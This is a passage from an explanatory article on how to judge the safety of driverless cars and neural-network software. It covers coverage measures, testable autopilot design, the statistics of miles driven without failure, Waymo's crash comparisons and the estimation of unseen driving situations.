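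If the night is a little darker, the outputs for the same person might be 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.0. The sum is then −0.1, and the car does not brake. This image activates only N2 and N3, which the earlier night image had already activated, so a tester relying on neuron coverage would discard it as redundant. The failure depends on how strongly the neurons respond, but neuron coverage records only whether each one passed the threshold. The threshold is also arbitrary. At 0.85, the three original images would cover only 50 percent of the neurons.

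Pei and colleagues combined neuron coverage with a way to find mistakes without a human judge. Their program, DeepXplore, gradually alters an image both to activate new neurons and to make several networks with the same job disagree. If one network steers left and two steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, and its inputs achieved neuron coverage on average 34.4 percent higher than the same number of random inputs. But it cannot find a mistake that all the networks share, and the results do not show whether its success came from the coverage or from the search for disagreement.

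Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2019), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed comparing each test with the training data instead. They record the outputs of selected neurons for the training images and for each test image. A test is surprising if its pattern of outputs is unlikely given the training patterns, or far from them. To calculate surprise coverage, a tester divides the range of surprise values into bands and finds the share that contain at least one test.

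A simplified version of surprise coverage measures the distance from a test image to the closest training image. In the four-neuron network, if the closest training image to the darker image is "person at night", the distance is √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.3. If distances are grouped into bands 0.2 wide, the darker image falls in a different band from a copy of the training image, so it could increase surprise coverage even though it adds nothing to neuron coverage.

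But surprise only measures how unfamiliar a test is, and a network can be wrong about familiar things. If the people who labelled the training images had marked everyone pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, a new image of such a person would be unsurprising, and the network would probably repeat the mistake. An image of random noise could also be very surprising without resembling anything a car will encounter.

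### Does higher neuron coverage improve the tests?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea on eight networks: four that recognised handwritten digits, two that recognised objects in photographs and two that steered a car. They built each test suite by altering 100 images with one of two standard methods for making adversarial examples. To the calculation they added a term that rewarded more varied neuron activity, which tended to raise coverage, and they set its weight at values from zero to 100,000. This produced 2,095 test suites containing more than 200,000 images in total.

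They then checked whether suites with higher neuron coverage fooled the network more often, contained more natural-looking images, and led to a more even spread of answers. For each property, they calculated 64 correlations and counted those of 0.7 or more as strong:

| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network more often | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
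| Looks more natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces a more even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Higher coverage rarely went with better tests, and trying to raise it often made the tests worse. On average, the altered images caused errors in the networks 65 percent of the time without the extra term for raising coverage, and 35 percent of the time when that term had its highest weight.

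Some of that fall comes from the method. The program was optimised both to fool the network and to vary its activity, so giving more weight to one goal left less for the other. The experiment is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about whether sets of ordinary photographs with higher coverage make better tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against pursuing coverage for its own sake, but they do not call it useless.

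Two other papers also cast doubt on coverage measures for neural networks. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the measures' earlier successes. Coverage measures divide a network's possible activity into many small cells. Adversarial examples turn up throughout these cells, while natural images are very sparse among them. A search designed to fool the network can therefore succeed almost anywhere, whether or not it fills new cells. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. Robustness here means resistance to small changes in the input.

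*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided test generation with methods that directly calculate which changes to an image will do the most damage. Coverage-guided generation was less effective, according to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which re-examined the 2020 work.

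Defenders of neuron coverage have tried to improve what it counts. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) focus the measure on the parts of the network that matter most to its decisions, and report that this was useful on several systems and datasets. This answers the complaint that neuron coverage treats every neuron as equally important. But their evaluation used adversarial examples, so it remains unclear how well the measure would find ordinary mistakes, such as missing a person on a dark night.

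### The trouble with having nothing to count

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tried to remove the arbitrary threshold with a measure called neural coverage (NLC). It is higher when the neurons' outputs are more spread out across the tests, and it also accounts for how neurons vary together. It did better than earlier measures in their experiments, but Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, argue that NLC lacks basic properties that any coverage measure needs.

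In their simplest example, which has one neuron, two tests give outputs of +10 and −10, so the variance, a standard measure of spread, is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so the larger set of tests has lower coverage. A tester who used NLC as a stopping rule could have enough tests, run more, and then have too few. That breaks the condition Weyuker relied on, that extra tests never make an adequate set inadequate.

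Yuan and colleagues suggested counting a test only if it raises the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two tests are ignored. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and ends at 62.5. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that the order alone could lower NLC by up to 10.42 percent. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot say what share of the work is complete. In their experiments, one layer contributed so much to the total that the others hardly counted.

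Two of these critics had proposed surprise adequacy, a rival measure, but their arithmetic is easy to check. It also points to a wider dilemma, because a threshold gives testers definite items to count but its position is arbitrary. Without a threshold, the measure reflects the network's activity more closely but gives testers no list to complete. Programs have statements and branches to count, but neural networks have no such ready-made items. Coverage may work better where a system built on a learned model has a countable part. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, studied language models that look up documents. They counted the passages that the tests retrieved and improved early fault detection by 10 to 25 percent over random selection.

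Kim and colleagues also question how researchers decide which measure is best. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that 10,000 different photographs must score higher than many noisy copies of 100 photographs. But the network's responses may vary as much across the noisy copies as across new scenes, even though most people would consider the 10,000 photographs more varied.

They also argue that coverage and fault-finding are separate properties. A suite of only adversarial images may expose many faults while leaving ordinary driving untested. This weakens some of the evidence against neuron coverage too, because much of that evidence is based on adversarial attacks. But a developer who reports 90 percent neuron coverage still has to give a separate reason to expect good behaviour on untested images.

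One alternative, input domain coverage, measures features of the images instead of the network's neurons. As Kim and colleagues describe it, a second network compresses each image into a small number of features, and coverage depends on how many combinations of those features the tests include. They report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. It resembles the covering arrays for weather and traffic, except that a network derives the factors. Testers no longer have to think of every factor, but they may struggle to explain to a regulator what the covered combinations mean.

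### Measuring coverage for the whole vehicle

Testers of a complete vehicle often cannot see inside its neural networks or obtain the training data. Neelofar and Aleti (2024) therefore developed measures in *Towards Reliable AI* that need only the test scenarios and their results. They describe each scenario by features such as speed or the number of right turns, then use machine learning to find the features that best separate passes from failures. They use these features to draw a two-dimensional map on which similar scenarios lie close together.

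Neelofar and Aleti take three measurements from the map: the area that all the tests occupy, the area in which failures dominate, and coverage. They measure coverage by estimating a boundary around all feasible scenarios and calculating the share of the space inside it that the tests occupy.

They tried these measures on 28,964 scenarios for Baidu's Apollo driving software and 5,639 scenarios for a lane-keeping system. About 45 percent of the scenarios in each set ended in failure, such as a collision or leaving the lane. From each set they drew 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios, varying the share of failures from 5 to 75 percent, and checked which measures rose with the number of failures.

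Only the area of the failing tests had a strong and statistically significant correlation in both sets. Coverage had a moderate but non-significant correlation, and total area had a very low one. Established measures of variety did not do consistently well either. One rose with the number of failures in the Apollo scenarios but fell as failures increased in the lane-keeping ones.

The successful measure is seriously limited as a test of adequacy because it is calculated from the failures. Samples with more failures usually have them spread over more of the map. If every test passes, the area is zero, whether the developer ran a thorough set of tests or a thousand easy ones. A team may be able to use the measure to see whether its failures are all of one kind, but not to decide when to stop testing.

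The coverage measure avoids this circularity, but its denominator is still a problem because Neelofar and Aleti based the boundary on the highest and lowest values in the existing tests. If no test exceeded 60 km/h, the map would leave out higher speeds and so would not show that they were untested. They suggest that limits from the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) would give a more meaningful boundary.

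The number of failing scenarios is also only a rough guide to the number of faults. Li and colleagues cite a testing tool that produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only four of the accidents were distinct. With another tool, other vehicles were to blame for 151 of 192 accidents. A coverage measure that correlates well with such counts may partly reflect repeated accidents, or accidents the car could not have avoided.

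In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) judge that neuron coverage provides only limited evidence about the safety of a whole system. They propose that developers make the system describe its surroundings explicitly, for example as "cyclist, ahead, moving left". Testers could then measure how many of the relevant objects, relationships and changes the tests include, and trace a failure to a particular description.

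This is still a research proposal, but it would give testers items that people understand and can connect to safety requirements. Testers would again have to decide which objects and relationships belong on the list. The method would also not cover the step from camera image to description. If the network describes a person as a shadow, the rest of the system may respond correctly to that wrong description. Zheng and colleagues accept that perception errors will carry over into these descriptions, and recommend that the system report its uncertainty and keep a simpler, verified controller ready to take over.

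### Retraining and old test results

Each time developers retrain a network to correct mistakes or add data, earlier test results may stop being valid. When programmers change conventional software, they can usually trace which parts depend on the changed lines and concentrate new tests there. A neural network does not divide into separate parts this way, because the same weights contribute to its answers in many different situations.

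The four-neuron network shows how a repair can cause a new fault. Suppose retraining halves the influence of N3, so that the car now brakes if N1 + N2 − 0.5 × N3 − N4 is greater than zero. The result for the person on the darker night rises from −0.1 to 0.3, so the car correctly brakes. But a plastic bag on the road might give outputs of 0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.0. The old result was −0.2, so the car drove on. The new result is 0.25, so the car brakes hard. If the developer reruns the three original tests and adds the darker night, all four pass and the new fault goes unnoticed.

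Retraining a neural network usually changes the outputs of its neurons. An image that activated a certain neuron before retraining may not activate it afterwards, so the old neuron coverage score may be wrong for the retrained network.

Average accuracy can hide these changes. Suppose the old network handles 950 of 1,000 recorded scenes correctly and the new one handles 960. The new network may have corrected ten mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 50 and made 40 new ones. Pei and colleagues improved some networks' accuracy by up to 3 percent by retraining them on images from DeepXplore, but higher accuracy does not guarantee that a network still passes every test it passed before.

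Regression testing (rerunning old tests after a change) can restore some of the test evidence that retraining puts in doubt. The developer would find the 40 new mistakes by comparing the two networks scene by scene. This takes little effort for recorded images, but for closed-loop tests the team has to run each scenario again in a simulator or on a track.

Rerunning the tests on a new network does not restore confidence in the untested cases between them. If testers had found that the old network handled many levels of darkness in one scene, they would have to repeat that work for the new one. Kim and colleagues suggest keeping images close to a network's decision boundaries for regression testing, since regressions may occur there. A fixed set of regression tests also loses value if developers keep retraining the network on its failures.

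### Designing a driving system so that hard tests cover easy ones

Li and colleagues accept most of these difficulties but argue that developers could avoid some by designing the autopilot, the software that chooses how a car moves, to be testable. If it has certain properties, they say, one well-chosen test can replace a very large number of others.

Suppose a car is 10 metres from joining a main road and moving at 5 metres per second. Another car is approaching on the main road at the speed limit of 15 metres per second, and a stopped vehicle blocks the road beyond the junction. If the joining car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches the junction in about 1.5 seconds at about 8.1 metres per second. The approaching car travels 23 metres in that time. If the joining car then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops after 6.5 metres. Ignoring vehicle lengths and any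 safety margin, the joining car can go first only if the approaching car is at least 23 metres away and the stopped vehicle is at least 6.5 metres past the junction.

The hardest case in which going first is safe lies at these two limits. Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if passing a hard case means that it also passes every easier one. A case is easier if every response that is safe in the hard case is also safe in the easier one. A rational autopilot that passes at 23 and 6.5 metres therefore also passes at every larger pair of distances.

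An autopilot is determinate if, when testers start a new test from any point in a manoeuvre, it continues as it did in the original test. If a determinate autopilot stops safely from 30 metres per second, that test also covers a car that starts braking at 20 metres per second from the point where the first car had slowed to that speed. Deterministic software gives the same result every time a test is repeated, but it may not be determinate, because it may behave differently when the test begins halfway through.

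The argument also needs braking and acceleration to be monotonic. For braking, this means that a car with a lower initial speed is never going faster after the same distance. A test that shows the car stops in time from 20 metres per second then also covers stopping from 10. For joining the road, testers can check a few starting speeds and cover those in between by using the time needed from the slower of two neighbouring speeds and the stopping distance from the faster.

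The number of tests could fall sharply. The example has four variables: the car's own distance and speed, and the distances of the other two vehicles. Ten values for each would mean 10,000 tests. If the autopilot is rational, one hard case replaces the 100 combinations of the other vehicles' distances, which leaves 100 tests. If it is also determinate, only the longest starting distance matters, which leaves ten tests, one for each speed. If its behaviour is monotonic, those ten results also cover the speeds in between. Testers would need some extra runs to find the limits, because they rarely know a car's exact acceleration and braking.

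Li and colleagues then tested eight openly available autopilots in four kinds of traffic conflict. Four had separate modules for tasks such as perception and planning. The other four were end-to-end AI systems, which turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. Five of the eight were not rational, including all four end-to-end systems. In some kinds of conflict, these four failed easier cases after passing a harder one in 1.7 to 7.3 percent of tests. Apollo, the only modular autopilot among the five, did the same in 3.9 percent of lane-change tests. In 12.7 percent of merging tests, it waited when it could safely have gone.

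None of the eight autopilots was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when a test began at that speed than when it had slowed to that speed from 30. Another autopilot, Carla, crossed a junction safely in one test. In a new test that started from a position and speed it had passed through in the first, Carla accelerated more gently and hit the approaching car.

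An autopilot may keep internal information, such as a target speed, that the new test did not reproduce. The two situations would then not have been identical, which could explain the result. If so, testers would have to add the autopilot's internal state to the variables they cover.

The failure percentages show that a common assumption in testing, that a system which handles the worst case will handle milder ones, was false for most of these autopilots. They do not estimate how often these systems would crash on a road, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases. They also do not show how commercial driverless taxis would perform.

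Li and colleagues conclude that developers must build these properties in from the start. For example, software that always brakes at a constant rate is determinate, because its next speed depends only on its present speed and the distance it travels. More generally, an autopilot could choose each step by applying one fixed rule to the current situation. This restricts the design and may rule out smoother or more flexible driving. Li and colleagues find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end AI system, so developers may have to give the learned component a smaller role.

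Their method also covers only a single conflict with one approaching vehicle, in which other drivers obey the rules and there are no roadworks. Developers would need other tests for a crash scene or a police traffic break, where nobody has defined which of two cases is harder.

Even in simple traffic, the situations that are hardest for braking may not be the hardest for perception. A pedestrian 20 metres away is harder to stop for than one 60 metres away, but usually easier to detect. If a car with monotonic braking stops in time for the nearer pedestrian, that test also covers braking for the farther one, but testers still have to check whether the network detects a person at 60 metres.

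## Can enough operating experience replace coverage?

A developer could drive the cars in real traffic and count the crashes instead of listing everything a driverless car must handle. In ordinary driving, the cars meet situations about as often as they naturally occur, including some that nobody thought to list. With enough miles, a developer can estimate quite well how often common kinds of crash happen. The method works much less well for deaths, rare situations, and places where the cars have not yet driven.

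### How many miles without a failure are enough?

Suppose a car has a probability *F* of causing a death in any one mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than *F*, the tester needs a record so long that a car with that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of achieving it:

(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3/*F*

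The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when *F* is very small, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied this formula to US roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

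Good cars will often fail this test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car with half their death rate has a 22 percent chance. Even a car with a tenth of their death rate would fail about a quarter of the time.

Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than putting an upper limit on it. To estimate a rate to within 20 percent, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the car is as safe as human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Less serious outcomes are much easier to measure:

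| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is 20 percent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A tester who drives the number of miles in the bottom row has an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If the car were only 5 percent safer, it would take 215 billion miles to show a lower death rate. Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic because the calculations treat the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that was safer than the human drivers of one decade might not be safer than those of the next.

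### One failure in a billion hours

Koopman and Wagner set a stricter target for a large fleet. They imagine a million vehicles that each drive for an hour a day, and allow one catastrophic computer failure every 1,000 days. That is one failure per billion hours, similar to the rates allowed for aircraft. Testers would need at least a billion hours of driving. The exposure formula gives 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand cars more than 300 years of driving day and night.

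Software researchers ran into the same obstacle much earlier. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

They also examined whether testers could find and repair faults during testing, then use the improving trend to predict the reliability of the final version. For one program from an earlier experiment, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the software met the target. The last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the ones before it.

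Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a record without failures says about the future. If an observer knows nothing else about a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. An observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the system an even chance of lasting another billion.

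### When the car, the place or the conditions change

All these calculations assume that the software stays the same, that the test conditions represent later use, and that failures occur independently. Developers of driverless cars routinely update the software and expand into new places, which breaks the first two assumptions. The third is doubtful when every car in a fleet runs the same program.

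Strictly speaking, the count of miles starts again with each software update. If a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks, each version covers 30 million miles. Even if nobody dies, the exposure formula gives an upper limit of 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate.

Discarding all the miles driven before an update seems too strict, because most updates change only part of the system's behaviour and developers intend them as improvements. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair could do. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reviews recent methods that use miles driven before a change as evidence about the new version. Some of these methods require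 evidence that the new version is an improvement, so developers would still need tests aimed at what they changed.

A system's record in one environment is also weak evidence of how it will perform in another. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody knew how to measure how much an environment stresses software, so testers could not convert a failure rate from one environment to another. A hundred million miles driven in Phoenix therefore provide no direct evidence about driving on snow.

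The same problem arises within a single city. If 1 percent of a fleet's miles are in heavy rain, 275 million miles include only 2.75 million in rain that heavy. If the fleet had no deaths, its record could support an upper bound of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles overall, but the bound for heavy rain would be 109 per 100 million. Expanding in stages limits the harm if a new place is more dangerous, but the first cars still have to enter it without a local record.

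The assumption of independence fails when one event affects many cars. Suppose a city has one major power cut in a year, which turns off all the traffic lights. A fleet of 3,000 cars may record thousands of miles during it, but those miles cover only one power cut. The cars may all cope because it happened at night, when the streets were quiet, or a single flaw could make them all fail and cause hundreds of incidents within an hour. Similarly, the three Waymo cars that entered the same freeway closure in November were not three independent samples of how the software handles roadworks.

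### What engineers know before the first mile

The exposure formula uses only a car's mileage record and ignores what is known about how the car was built. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) combine road results with evidence from design and verification. This is closer to how companies work, because they have some reason to think a car is safe before they put it on the road.

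What engineers can conclude from a record without deaths depends heavily on earlier evidence. Suppose a new car is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 3. Over 100 million miles, a good car has a 61 percent chance of causing no deaths and a bad car has a 5 percent chance. If engineers initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that the car was bad, a record without deaths lowers that chance to 0.9 percent. If they started at 50 percent, the same record lowers it only to 7.6 percent, about eight times as high.

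Developers could exploit this by starting with confidence they cannot justify. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state only the few beliefs they can support with evidence, and the calculation uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with those beliefs. Strong claims are still hard to prove this way, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers from someone who co-wrote a reply to the RAND study. Confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence engineers could justify beforehand.

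Littlewood and Strigini had found the same dependence in an extreme case. If testers can run a system for only 1,000 hours but want even odds that it will last a million, they essentially have to believe it has those odds before they start. Tests on particular situations are one way to justify that initial belief, so this method uses coverage evidence rather than replacing it.

The detail in the record matters too. Salako and Muhammad describe a monitor that either allows the car's next move or intervenes. In a made-up log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily twice and misses two dangers. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor cannot tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious uses of such coarse records can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

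Better logs help, but some outcomes are hard to classify. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, as they do when a safety driver takes over.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Some fleets have now driven far enough that their rates of common crashes can be measured. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

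Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then adjusts for where in each county its cars drive most, because dense districts usually have more crashes.

The two sets of records must also count crashes the same way. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo counts how many of its own cars are in crashes, so it compares that number with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes. With the figures in this example, comparing it with the number of crashes would make Waymo's cars look about twice as dangerous.

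Waymo also raises the human injury figure because people do not report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. That is still large, and the comparison of crashes in which an airbag deployed shows an 82 percent reduction without any such adjustment. The company's published percentages and differences imply roughly these totals:

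| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Injury crashes and airbag deployments are frequent enough to judge with some confidence. There were only three serious crashes, but the gap is so wide that chance is an unlikely explanation. By a standard calculation, three observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine over this distance, which would still be 85 percent below the human figure.

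Deaths are too rare to compare on their own. At the national rate in the RAND study, human drivers would cause about three deaths in the 271 million miles Waymo has driven, although that rate includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo does not report deaths separately and acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its total is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND study, but that figure applies only if the software does not change and no deaths occur. Waymo combines miles from many software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare.

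The reduction also varies by city and type of crash. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65 percent fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. The larger reduction in San Francisco therefore comes mostly from the higher human rate there. Across all cities, the reduction was 96 percent for injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48 percent for rear-end crashes.

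### Independent checks and disagreements

In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of crashes involving driverless cars and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They judged that only 22 percent of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged met this standard.

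Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The agreement on injuries is good evidence that Waymo's result does not depend on how the company adjusted the data. But the IIHS study relied on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily, and other companies do not supply theirs.

The results by city were less consistent. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the crash rate was 76 percent lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though the sample was small. The overall comparison included just 64 driverless Waymo crashes, so the figures for individual cities are much less certain.

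IIHS president David Harkey said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the current data collection system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every crash description by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow. They limit their results to the vehicles they studied. Another company's cars, or Waymo's cars on new kinds of road, would need separate evidence.

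Human drivers may also be too easy a benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, takes the opposite view. Its chief executive complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record.

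Waymo replies that its study measures the effect on present road safety, so the average driver is the right comparison. It cannot calculate a crash rate for sober drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles drunk drivers cover. It cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Older vehicles are therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but drunk driving could still account for some of it.

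Another objection is that driverless taxis are sometimes empty, so fewer people are at risk in a crash. Waymo answers that its measure includes people outside the car, and that airbags deploy even in an empty car. The similar reduction in airbag crashes suggests that empty cars explain little of the result.

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and covers only cities without appreciable snowfall. It also does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. These limits do not undermine the result for the streets where the cars drove, but they make it weak evidence for other conditions.

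Waymo argues that its low crash rates show its cars can handle difficult situations. This is convincing for situations that arise regularly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but much weaker for rare ones. Suppose a certain situation occurs once in a million miles, the software always handles it wrongly, and one mistake in 100 injures someone. In 271 million miles, it would cause about three of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, so the company could still report an 82 percent reduction even though the software failed every time.

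Driving many uneventful miles also tests very little. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches a green light and can continue at the same speed. A careful system and a reckless one would both pass. Li and colleagues consider driving on public roads necessary but ineffective at covering rare, complex incidents.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A developer cannot list unseen situations, but can estimate how often they will turn up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this kind of problem while breaking codes in the Second World War. Their rule uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once:

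probability that the next observation is a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ total observations

Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 trips by the most unusual situation in each, and 50 types of situation appear exactly once. The chance that the next trip brings a new type is about 50 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5 percent. This is because, if the trips were put in random order, the last one would bring a new type only if that type appeared nowhere else in the record, which is true of 50 trips in 10,000.

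At 10,000 trips a day, this means about 50 trips the next day will involve something not on the list. The developer cannot tell from the estimate what those situations are or whether the car can handle them. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides situations into types. If a red van and a blue van count as different, many more types will appear only once, and the estimated chance of a new one will rise. The estimate applies only if future trips resemble past ones, so it would fail if the fleet moved to a city with trams.

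Developers of scenario databases need to know when they have collected enough scenarios. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, study whether scenarios from recorded driving cover the operational design domain (ODD). Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat the question as a version of the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buying stickers one at a time gets most of the common ones quickly but may wait a long time for the last rare one.

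Hauer and colleagues take the known scenario types and their frequencies, then add one hypothetical, unseen type. They use repeated random draws to calculate how many recorded scenarios it would take to see every type at least once. If the hypothetical type is much rarer than the others, that number depends almost entirely on its probability. The chance of missing a type with probability *p* in *n* scenarios is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so seeing it at least once with 99 percent confidence takes about 4.6/*p* scenarios. The exposure formula is the same, but with a death in place of a new scenario type.

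In one example, with 45 known types of highway scenario and an imaginary type that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, a developer would need about 46,600 recorded scenarios to be reasonably confident of having seen any type that common. For a type that makes up one in 100,000, the developer would need about 513,000. A collection of 50,000 would be large enough in the first case but far too small in the second.

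Several rare types make the task harder because the developer has to wait for the last of them to appear. Another example had 30 types of city driving, half of which each made up between one and five in 10,000 scenarios. Even when the imaginary type made up one in 1,000, the developer needed about 62,000 scenarios, compared with about 4,600 in the examples without such rare types.

The number of very rare types of situation matters even more for safety than for completing the list. In each of two hypothetical cities, one trip in 1,000 includes a situation that the car cannot yet handle. The first city has 10 types of these situations, each occurring once in 10,000 trips. The second has 10,000 types, each occurring once in 10 million trips. The developer drives a million trips in each city and perfectly fixes every problem that appears.

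| After a million trips | 10 types | 10,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Average appearances of each type | 100 | 0.1 |
| Types found and repaired | all 10, almost certainly | about 950 |
| Trips with an unsolved situation | almost none | about 1 in 1,100 |

In the second city, the developer has repaired 950 problems and barely reduced the failure rate. The developer could detect this with the Turing and Good rule. About 905 of the problem types found would have appeared only once, and dividing 905 by a million trips gives roughly 0.09 percent, which matches the remaining failure rate of about 1 in 1,100.

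Nobody knows which city real traffic resembles more. Conventional software gives some reason to worry, because Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing problems as they appear could work better if one repair, such as better braking for any unfamiliar object, solved hundreds of rare situations at once. Testers would then need evidence that the repair works on objects they have not tried.

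Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires independent samples, and that developers have no easy way to decide how rare a type must be for missing it to be acceptable. They also warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal situations found in the mountains. Even a complete list of types would not show that the car can handle the different cases within each one.

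Recorded drives do not automatically supply those tests, because the same traffic can lead to a different situation after a software update. In an example from Hauer and colleagues, a version that keeps larger distances stays in its lane, so the recorded scene no longer tests a lane change. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt later argued that reusing recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing and that each new system needs new test cases.

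### Why conventional cars never needed this proof

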